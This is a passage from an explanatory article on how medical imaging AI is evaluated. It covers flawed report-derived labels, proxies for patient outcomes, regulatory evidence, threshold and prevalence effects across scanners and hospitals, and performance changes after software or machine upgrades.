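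Experts can instead label the images directly. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from images with labels from reports for 650 X-rays from Cambridge. Two consultants labelled the images without seeing the reports, and separately labelled the reports without seeing the images. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. The report labels were negative for 59% of the findings marked positive on the images, and the image labels were negative for 40% of the findings marked positive in the reports.

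The image labels can also be wrong. The consultants who labelled the images had only the picture, while the radiologist who wrote the report could use the patient's history to interpret a vague shadow. The consultants also often disagreed with one another about the images. Their agreement on atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they labelled reports, their agreement on the four main findings was between 0.80 and 0.94. This consistency makes report labels attractive to developers, but consistent labels can still be wrong about the lung.

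The choice of label can change which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of image-and-text models on atelectasis, first by the image labels and then by the report labels. The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.2, so a hospital could easily choose a model using the first ranking that it would reject using the second. The labels agreed better on fluid around the lungs, and the two rankings of all the models tested were nearly identical for that condition.

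### When the test has the same flaw

Testing seldom exposes bad labels, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images.

Oakden-Rayner found an example in the NIH collection, where software also extracted the labels from reports. "Emphysema" usually means a lung disease that destroys the air sacs, but doctors also use the word for air trapped under the skin, and the software didn't distinguish the two. In a sample of 50 X-rays with the label, 86% showed air under the skin. A network trained on these labels would learn to detect air under the skin, and it would score well at detecting "emphysema" on test images with the same labels. It would then miss the lung disease in a clinic, and the test results would not have revealed the problem.

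Even a label that a radiologist assigns directly can mean something other than what its users assume. For MURA, a Stanford collection of arm and hand X-rays, radiologists marked each examination as normal or abnormal during their ordinary work. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 of the images and found that the original labels had caught 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases of joint wear. Members of the Stanford team suggested that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. That is a sensible way to report on an elderly patient's wrist, but a developer who used these labels to detect joint wear would be training a network to ignore some of it.

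### Asking the patient

In all these cases, the label came from a doctor's judgement. In 2021, a team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley instead trained a research model on patients' reports of their own pain.

Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays receive the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

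A network trained to reproduce the grade would have missed whatever the grade missed, so it could not have helped to decide between these explanations. The team instead trained a network to predict each patient's pain score from the X-ray, using 25,049 images for development and testing it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores averaged 10.6 points worse. Adjusting for the doctors' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's score also accounted for more of the gap between richer and poorer patients (32%, against 16% for the grade) and between patients with and without a college degree (30% against 8%).

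The network predicted pain better than the grade did even among patients of the same race, so it was not merely recognising race. That shortcut was possible because networks can infer race from X-rays, and one that did so could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting anything wrong with their knees. I think a second experiment is more convincing because it removed the opportunity to learn the association between race and pain.

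The team retrained the network on data with no Black patients, so it could not have learned that they report more pain. It still accounted for more than twice as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for nearly five times as much as the grade. The further gain could come from signs of damage that are more common in Black patients' knees, or partly from recognising race.

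The choice of label could affect treatment. Surgeons are more likely to replace a knee that looks badly damaged on an X-ray. If they still required severe pain but used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested whether the additional patients would benefit. Pain is also a proxy, though it is much closer than the grade to what a patient wants a doctor to fix. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

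### More cancers found, fewer deaths?

Organised mammography programmes reduce deaths from breast cancer by 20–30%, according to *Bridging Pixels and Practice*. They save lives because doctors find some tumours early enough for treatment to work better, which is why detection is used as a proxy for survival. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save proportionally more lives.

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. It differs from a false alarm because the woman does have cancer, and the biopsy correctly shows it. Suppose a programme finds 60 cancers in 10,000 women, and new software raises that to 70. The detection rate would rise by a sixth whether the ten extra cancers were deadly or harmless. If they were all harmless, ten women would have treatment they didn't need, and nobody would live longer.

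No test can identify which of the ten women were overdiagnosed, because treatment removes the tumour and nobody sees what it would have done. Researchers have to compare large groups of screened and unscreened women over many years. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, the unscreened group should eventually have as many diagnosed cancers as the screened group. If it never does, the remaining difference is an estimate of overdiagnosis.

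Screening is more likely to find slow-growing tumours, which matter least, than fast-growing ones. If women attend every three years, a slow tumour that is visible for six years before it causes symptoms will be present at two visits, while a fast one that is visible for only one year has a one in three chance of being present at a visit. Software that detects smaller lesions makes every tumour visible for longer, but it adds the most time for slow ones. A small, early lesion also counts as much towards sensitivity as a large, aggressive one.

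Survival statistics can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 70 whatever her doctors do. If they diagnose her at 67, she survives for three years after the diagnosis. If AI brings the diagnosis forward to 64, she survives for six and counts as a five-year survivor, although she still dies at 70.

Kelly and colleagues' results offer some reassurance that the AI was not mainly adding the mildest cancers. They classed all invasive cancers, and the most abnormal of those still confined to the milk ducts, as higher-risk. In their simulation, a human reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and 215 of these were higher-risk. This combination missed 40 that the two humans had found, of which 35 were higher-risk. However, some invasive cancers grow slowly, and the classification can't show how many of the 215 women would have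 lived longer with an earlier diagnosis.

### What regulators ask for

Manufacturers seeking authorisation mostly submit evidence about proxies. A standalone test compares the software's output with a reference standard on stored images. In a reader study, radiologists read the same images with and without the software, and researchers compare their accuracy. For triage software, manufacturers may also measure how quickly it sends a notification. Notification time is reasonable to measure, but a fast notification doesn't help a patient who then waits two hours for a surgeon.

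The 510(k) route doesn't require all of these tests for every product, and the older device used for comparison may itself have reached the market by the same route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to devices that did not use AI.

Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices in all specialties. They found sensitivity reported in 24% of the summaries, results on efficiency, such as time to treatment, for five devices, and results on patient outcomes for three. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) covers radiology alone. Of 717 devices with documents, 56 had been tested with a human operator and 208 had undergone some kind of clinical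 testing. Manufacturers may have done tests that the summaries leave out, and some of these products only process or manage images, so a reader study would make little sense for them. The scarcity of testing with human operators is harder to excuse for products whose safety depends on a radiologist checking the output.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main result was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. The paper relied largely on trial numbers in FDA documents, so its count will have missed trials that a manufacturer didn't list there.

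European rules put more emphasis on clinical evaluation and on monitoring after a product goes on sale. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* argues that a high score on old images can't meet that standard by itself, and that a manufacturer needs separate evidence that the output corresponds to the patient's condition and that using it helps.

### The case for proxies

A regulator that judged screening AI by deaths would have to wait a very long time for results. Suppose 4 in 1,000 screened women would die of breast cancer within ten years, and AI could reduce this by a tenth. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need roughly 740,000 women and a decade of follow-up. By then, the manufacturer would have replaced the software several times, and hospitals would have replaced many of their X-ray machines. If the AI worked, women outside the trial would have missed its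 benefits in the meantime.

Proxies are therefore unavoidable, so researchers have to decide which ones to trust. Comparing many trials can show whether treatments or programmes that improved the proxy also improved the outcome, and by how much. This is better evidence than a correlation between the proxy and the outcome in individual patients. For example, women with small tumours live longer than women with large ones, but that doesn't prove that finding more small tumours makes anyone live longer. Even a relationship that holds across trials may not hold for a new technology that finds a different mix of cancers.

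For breast screening, the number of interval cancers, which surface between screening visits, is a better candidate than the number of cancers found. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a review that found no proof that detection by AI improves health, relays a recommendation to use this measure. Overdiagnosis doesn't improve it, because finding a harmless tumour that would never have surfaced raises the detection rate but leaves the number of interval cancers unchanged. If that number falls, the AI has probably caught some tumours that were growing fast enough to matter.

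The interval cancer rate needs other measures alongside it, because a programme that recalled every woman would have very few interval cancers. It is available within two or three years, while mortality results take ten or more, and the Swedish MASAI trial has already reported it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, found that no trial of AI in breast screening had yet reported results on mortality. Until one does, nobody can say how many lives are saved when AI lowers the interval cancer rate by a given amount.

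## Why does a model that works in one hospital do worse in another?

Even when the labels are sound, a test result only shows how a model performed on particular machines and patients, under particular working conditions. Another hospital may differ in all of these. Distribution shift is a difference between the images or patients a model was built on and those it is now used on. It clearly harms the performance of a model that relies on a shortcut, like Zech's pneumonia network, which had learned to recognise hospitals.

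A model without shortcuts can also do worse. A different scanner can change its scores, and a hospital may have patients whose disease is harder to see. Where the disease is rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false even if the model is as accurate as before. In a busy clinic, staff may not be able to take pictures the software accepts, and a slow internet connection can delay results. These causes need different remedies. A new threshold can correct for a scanner that lowers every score, but it won't fix a slow connection.

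### One threshold, three X-ray machines

The breast screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen uses X-ray machines from several manufacturers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 stored mammograms from six of the programme's sites. The product scores each examination from 0 to 100. Radiologists had found 115 cancers at screening, and another 15 were found within a year.

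The team first chose one threshold for all the machines, using the common rule of picking the score that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. They then used the same rule to choose a separate threshold for each machine.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
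| Women flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed at 23 | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed at that threshold | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

With the shared threshold, the software missed more than a third of the screen-detected cancers on the Philips machines. This would not have been apparent from the programme's overall results, because across all three machines the AI would have detected 4.81 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.07 for the radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance.

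Differences between the women don't explain the low Philips scores, which were still about 10 points lower on average after the team adjusted for age, breast density, family history, earlier breast surgery and whether it was a woman's first screening. An iCAD executive told the team that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so Blum and colleagues suspect that the network had seen too few Philips images. They couldn't rule out other causes, such as the way Philips processes its images. The product's licence covered all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed.

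Separate thresholds fixed part of the problem. The share of women flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7%, about 1,300 fewer women, and the number of missed screen-detected cancers fell from 16 to 14. The software found four more cancers on the Philips machines but two fewer on the Siemens machines, where the rule had raised the threshold from 23 to 37. The rule gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity, which is about one cancer in this programme, and a percentage point of specificity, which is about 225 false alarms. A programme that gives more priority to avoiding missed cancers would choose lower thresholds.

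The separate thresholds could not fix how the software ranked the mammograms. On the Philips machines it still missed 8 of 33 cancers, compared with 6 of 82 on the other two. Lowering a threshold corrects for uniformly low scores, but it can't separate a cancer from a healthy breast with the same score. About two thirds of Philips mammograms scored 4 or less, so a threshold of 5 would still flag about a third of the women. Radiologists had found all eight missed cancers on the same images, so the signs were visible.

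These numbers are small, so the software's sensitivity for Philips images could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The team also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which makes the separate thresholds look better than they would on new images. The radiologists had read the images without the AI, so its misses harmed nobody. In live use, a radiologist who reads images from all three machines could also misinterpret the scores. A score of 20 is unusually high for a Philips mammogram, but about a quarter of Siemens mammograms score at least that much. If she didn't know this, she might dismiss a suspicious spot on a Philips image because the score looked ordinary.

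Setting a threshold for each machine also takes a lot of data. The programme needed two years to collect 33 screen-detected cancers on its Philips machines. A hospital that didn't want to wait could instead choose thresholds that flag the same share of women on every machine. The Philips threshold would have to be around 6 to roughly match the Siemens machines. This would correct for generally lower scores, but it wouldn't reveal that the software ranks Philips images badly.

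### Setting the threshold on the wrong women

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage a badly chosen threshold can do. The researchers tested three AI systems on stored Swedish mammograms from 6,028 women with cancer and 27,422 without. They set each system's threshold to detect as many cancers as two radiologists had, once using a representative group and once using a deliberately unrepresentative one, then compared the results.

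When the team set the threshold on GE images and used it on Philips images, the systems detected 11–33% more cancers but raised 63–442% more false alarms. If the right threshold gives 3 false alarms per 100 women, a 442% increase raises that to about 16. When the team set the threshold on Philips images and used it on GE images, false alarms fell by 39–78%, but cancers detected also fell by 13–33%.

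All three systems did better on Philips images than on GE images, the opposite of the Swiss result. So neither manufacturer's machines are bad for AI in general, and a hospital has to test its own combination of software and machine.

Differences between patients can have the same effect as differences between machines. The systems were less accurate for women in their forties than for women over 70, and less accurate for dense breasts, which are more common in younger women and can hide a tumour. To detect enough cancers in these groups, a system needs a low threshold. When the team set thresholds on women aged 40–49 and then used them on women of all ages, the systems detected 19–36% more cancers but raised 130–232% more false alarms. The difference between patients would be much larger if a hospital used software on children after its makers had tested it only on adults.

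Some of the mismatches were too extreme to be likely in practice, such as one in which all the women with cancer were 55 or younger and all the healthy women were older. But the mismatch between brands of machine, which produced the largest errors in the study, could easily happen if a manufacturer set a threshold on one brand and sold the product to a hospital that uses another. A hospital can also create a mismatch by upgrading the software on its existing machines.

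### Software that did transfer

Some products perform about equally well on different manufacturers' machines. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), Sharma, Ng and colleagues tested a product called Mia on 275,900 stored examinations from seven sites in the UK and Hungary, which used machines from four manufacturers. Mia's developer, Kheiron, had already fixed the threshold using other patients. Across the British sites, which had Hologic, GE and Siemens machines, Mia alone had a sensitivity of 76.9% to 79.9% and a specificity of 89.2% to 89.9%. In the Swiss study, by contrast, sensitivity at the shared threshold was 90.5% on two of the machines and 65.7% on the third.

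Sharma and colleagues also simulated using Mia as the second reader. With machines from each of the four manufacturers, none of which was Philips, the combination did about as well as two human readers or better. This is weaker evidence that the software transfers, because when Mia disagreed with the first reader, the simulation used a decision that a human had made at the time. Kheiron paid for part of the study and employed several of its authors, although an outside firm did the main statistical analysis.

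Even when a model's AUC is stable across machines, the same threshold may not work equally well on all of them. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) tested another product, Transpara, on 17,777 stored mammograms from one European institution. It reported an AUC of 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on Hologic machines, and concluded that the product was robust. But at the same threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% on the Siemens machines and 81.8% on the Hologic ones. Only 33 women in the Hologic group had cancer, so the gap amounts to about three cancers and could be due to chance. The overall difference in scores was not due to chance. The median score was 5.83 on Siemens machines and 4.86 on Hologic ones.

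Transpara's developers had trained it on images from four manufacturers, and there is good evidence that this helps. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, trained research models to recognise dense breasts, using images from 2,169 women for each model. A model trained only on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images, the last of which is little better than guessing. A model trained on an equal mix of all three did best overall, but the GE-only model did better on GE images.

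Hologic and Siemens machines use the same type of X-ray detector and GE uses another, which might explain why the Hologic model worked on Siemens images. The manufacturers also process their images differently, and Hickman and colleagues couldn't tell which difference was responsible. A hospital can't predict from the brand names alone whether a product will work on its machines, especially if the developer doesn't publish which machines supplied the training images.

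### The same accuracy, more false alarms

A model can match its advertised sensitivity and specificity in a new hospital and still disappoint its users. Suppose two hospitals each run the same software on 10,000 scans, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity at both.

Suppose two hospitals each use the same software on 10,000 patients. In the first hospital, 10% of patients have the disease. The software flags 900 of the 1,000 sick patients and 450 of the 9,000 healthy ones, so a third of its flags are false. In the second, 1% have the disease. The software flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so about 85% of its flags are false.

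The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds of disease × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The last part is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, in both hospitals. In the first, the odds of disease are 1 to 9, so the odds that a flag is right are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. In the second, the odds of disease are 1 to 99, so the odds that a flag is right are 18 to 99, or 2 to 11.

*Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes a product that had this problem in live use. The software searches CT scans for a blocked large artery in the brain, a cause of severe strokes that doctors must treat quickly. Over 27 days in September 2021, 48 patients in one hospital's emergency department had the scan, and two had a blockage. The software flagged both, but four of its six flags were false. The manufacturer had reported that 95–98%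 of flags were right. The radiologists came to see the software as inaccurate, and the hospital stopped using it.

Scaringi and colleagues blame the difference in disease rates. About 4% of the hospital's patients had a blockage, compared with 45–62% of the patients in the manufacturer's figures. Calculation supports this explanation, since at the 100% sensitivity and 92% specificity they measured, 91–95% of flags would have been right among the manufacturer's patients. However, they measured sensitivity on only two patients with a blockage, so the study provides little evidence about how many strokes the software would miss in the long run.

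Scaringi and colleagues call the radiologists' reaction a cognitive bias, the "accuracy paradox", in which people judge an accurate tool to be inaccurate because most of its alarms are false. That seems a little unfair, since the radiologists were right about the alarms. If they had known what share of alarms to expect to be false at a disease rate of 4%, they could have decided in advance whether finding two strokes sooner was worth four false alarms a month. Scaringi and colleagues recommend giving radiologists such figures.

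The problem also occurs with conditions other than stroke. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives the example of an authorised product that detects unsuspected blood clots in the lungs. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity 95%, but where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its flags are false.

### Arteries that are harder to read

Hospitals also differ in which forms of a disease their patients have. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion CADt AI Algorithms* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), as summarised in the American College of Radiology's *ACR 2025 Economics Forum*, tested two FDA-cleared stroke products on data from two American medical centres. The products' sensitivity was similar to the manufacturers' figures in the largest arteries of the brain but lower in the smaller branches. In quite a few cases, the software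 couldn't interpret the scan at all. A hospital that applied the manufacturers' figures to every blocked artery would have overestimated the products' sensitivity.

*Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) evaluated a product from Aidoc on 3,031 emergency scans from ten Swedish hospitals. The product found 92.8% of blockages in large arteries and 76.1% of those in medium ones. If 80% of blockages were in large arteries at one hospital and 30% at another, the product's overall sensitivity would be about 89% at the first and 81% at the second, even with the same software and scanners.

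Overall, Aidoc's product was about as sensitive as the radiologists' reports (81.7% against 81.2%). It identified blockages that radiologists had missed in 42 examinations and raised only 11 false alarms. About 8% of the patients had a blockage, which is closer to the rate at Scaringi's hospital than to the manufacturer's figures there. About 94% of the flags were still right, because the specificity was 99.6% instead of 92%. A product can therefore work well where disease is uncommon, but only if it very rarely flags a healthy patient.

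The Swedish study's sensitivities for both the software and the radiologists are probably too high. Experts reread only the scans that the software or the radiologists had marked as positive or doubtful, so a scan with a blockage that both had missed counted as healthy. The software's sensitivity also excludes the 7.5% of scans for which it gave no valid result.

### Poor light and slow internet

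Staff notice when software returns no result, but the patient still needs an answer. This became a serious problem when Google took its eye screening software to Thailand. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, who typically took one to two weeks to reply. Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

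Earlier tests had gone well, but they had left out the unclear photographs that would later cause trouble. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using the software on patients as part of a supervised study. Google had designed it to reject any eye photograph below a set quality, because a blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. The clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean losing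 a day's wages. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing pictures of eyes they believed to be healthy.

The software also had to send each picture over the internet, and several clinics had poor connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. When the system worked, nurses could identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner.

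Rejecting a poor photograph is defensible, because guessing from it would turn a visible failure into a silent one. The problem was that clinics then sent some patients on unnecessary trips. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede reports that the team changed the procedure during the study so that an eye specialist reviewed a rejected photograph alongside the patient's records before a clinic asked the patient to travel. This prevented some of the unnecessary trips without changing the model.

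The software graded pictures well. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) report on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where the software gave results on the spot and specialists checked every picture as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and almost the same specificity. The study screened patients between December 2018 and March 2020, at about the time that Beede and colleagues were recording the rejected pictures and the queues in Thai clinics.

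Google has since moved from studies to licensing. In October 2024, it announced that partner companies in India and Thailand would aim for 6 million free screenings over ten years. Wang (2025), in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*, puts the Thai share at about 1 million. These figures are targets. The best evidence from routine use so far comes from India.

Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites, after the software had screened some 600,000 people. For the most severe forms of the disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. Only 3.7% of the patients had those forms, so about half of the software's flags for them were false. The accuracy figures cover the 3,941 patients whose photographs were good enough to grade and exclude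 the other 596, or 13% of the sample.

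## How can results change after a model has been approved and installed?

A hospital can test an AI product on its own patients and machines, choose a suitable threshold, and still get different results a year later. The X-ray manufacturer may change how its machines process images, the AI's developer may release a new version, or a staff member may rename a type of scan, which stops its images from reaching the AI.

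### An upgrade in Aberdeen

In 2023, a team from the University of Aberdeen and the local health service published a test of Mia, Kheiron's breast screening product. They ran it on 55,916 stored screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions X-ray units. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from other Hologic machines, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. Two authors worked for Kheiron, which ran the software without seeing which women had cancer.

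The team first used Kheiron's preset threshold, 0.1117 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but its scores were too high for the threshold. Kheiron then used a sample of the examinations, provided by the team, to calculate a threshold for this site, 0.2938.

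The new threshold exposed a second problem. The team plotted Mia's recall rate month by month and found that it had jumped on four of the five X-ray units, each at a different time. Mia would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women in a month before the jump, and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The team then checked the image headers, the technical data stored with each picture, and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray units' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

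The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade was responsible. A change in the women attending would probably have affected all the units at about the same time, and Mia had not changed. The upgrade hardly affected the human readers. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and sensitivity and specificity both rose slightly.

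Kheiron then calculated separate thresholds for images taken before the upgrade (0.2712) and after it (0.4319). The images taken after the upgrade included so few cancers that the team had to supply 35 more to make the second threshold reliable. The results below are for 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set the thresholds.

| | Preset threshold | Separate thresholds | First human reader |
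|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers found, of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |

Using the separate thresholds would have spared about 16,000 women a recall but missed 21 more cancers. The recall rate of 13.0% would still have been above the 9% that the British programme accepts after double reading and arbitration, so human readers would have had to dismiss many of Mia's flags.

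No woman was affected, because the team ran Mia on old images. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) describes the case as a problem that a clinical team noticed at a working site after a routine upgrade. It also attributes the recall rate of nearly 50% to the upgrade, but that figure came from the preset threshold.

### Twelve sites in London

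Kelly and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested Google's AI on current patients. They ran it in shadow mode at 12 sites of two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24 and included 9,266 women. They had chosen its thresholds using images from about 2016.

In roughly the first two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Yet the AUC was 0.98, the same as on the stored images when the team used a comparable reference standard.

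The team reset the thresholds without waiting to learn which women had cancer. They aimed to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's and to limit the expected number of arbitrations. In the following weeks, the AI recalled 6.7% of women at the first service and 10.0% at the second, compared with 4.7% for the first readers at both. The first service just met the recall target, and the second missed it by more than three points.

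The X-ray machines were probably part of the cause. In the stored images, Google's AI had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen, but only 6.3% of those examined on an older Hologic model. Two companies' products therefore gave unexpectedly high scores on the same type of machine. Kelly and colleagues also point to a different mix of patients and to human readers who had become more specific since 2016. The change in readers would widen the gap between them and the AI, but it can't explain a rise in the AI's own recall rate.

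### Why the AUC stays the same

In this invented example, a product's AUC stays the same while its results change greatly. The scores of healthy women follow a normal curve with a mean of 0, and the scores of women with cancer follow one with a mean of 2.3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the product flags any score above 1.28. An upgrade to the X-ray unit then either raises or lowers every score by 0.75. The table shows the results for 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer.

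| | Before the upgrade | Scores 0.75 higher | Scores 0.75 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women flagged | 995 (10%) | 2,957 (30%) | 210 (2%) |
| Cancers flagged, of 80 | 68 (85%) | 77 (96%) | 49 (61%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 3% | 19% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The AUC is the probability that a random woman with cancer scores higher than a random healthy woman. The difference between their scores has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41), so it is above zero 95% of the time. If the upgrade adds 0.75 to both scores, the difference stays the same, and so does the AUC.

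Pooling the images from before and after the upgrade would not help much. If half the women came from each period and the upgrade had raised the scores, the pooled AUC would be 0.94 instead of 0.95, and few people would investigate a drop that small.

The scores in Aberdeen and London were too high, which is safer than too low because somebody has to deal with the many unnecessary flags. When scores fall, radiologists see fewer flags, and a larger share of them are correct. In the example, the software would seem to have improved even though it missed 19 more cancers.

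### When the AI is the part that changes

Developers also update the AI itself, and a new version can use a different scale under the same name. Some of the clearest evidence comes from tuberculosis screening, where software scores a chest X-ray and the programme asks people with high scores for a sputum sample. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of one such product on X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

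| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Median score, out of 100 | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 40 | 79.8% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Specificity at a threshold of 40 | 57.4% | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| People sent for a sputum test at 40 | 27.0% | 45.9% | 10.3% |
| Threshold closest to a radiologist's sensitivity | 40 | 47 | 20 |

A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40 would have missed 33 of the 99 cases instead of 11. Its laboratory bill would have fallen by more than three quarters, and the new version would have looked at least as good as the old one by AUC. True sensitivity is probably lower for all three versions, because people with no symptoms and no sign of disease on the X-ray did not give sputum, and some of them may have had tuberculosis.

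An update can also increase false positives. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, tested an old and a new version of another product on stored X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for tuberculosis. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78. But when the new version was used with the old version's threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, so a programme would have run 36% more laboratory tests to find 7% more cases.

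When Codlin and colleagues raised the threshold to restore the old sensitivity of about 90%, the new version's specificity was 43.2%, no better than the old version's. The improvement in AUC was real but came mostly from thresholds at which the software would miss a quarter to three quarters of cases. A screening programme would not normally use such a threshold, so it would gain little from the update.

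Studies disagree about whether version 7 of CAD4TB is better than version 6. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products* found that it was, while Fehr and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC. Both found that the same threshold gave different results in the two versions. The first study recommends evaluating each new version as a new product, because the developer may have changed the underlying network substantially. According to Fehr and colleagues, developers have treated the details of their updates as trade secrets, so a programme may not know whether an update only makes the software faster or changes every score.

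Software updates can be large. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes two updates that a developer made to mammography software while it was being monitored on new patients. The first, in month nine, added a new type of finding and changed how the software estimated probabilities. The second, in month 15, replaced the network's architecture. Accuracy improved slightly after each update.

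### Better on average, worse for some women

A new version can detect more cancers on average and still miss some that the old version would have caught. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 stored Norwegian mammograms. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, while the share of all examinations with that score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

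With the new version, 58 of the 737 screen-detected cancers moved up to the top score and 11 dropped out of it. Both radiologists had found three of those 11 at least moderately suspicious, so the new version gave lower scores to some cancers that were fairly visible to people. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to the top score and 24 dropped out of it, so the number with that score fell by one, to 89.

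The new version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, compared with 25.2% for the old version. It may have moved closer to the radiologists' judgement, including their mistakes, without getting better at finding the cancers they missed. However, its AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928 even when Larsen and colleagues counted the interval cancers.

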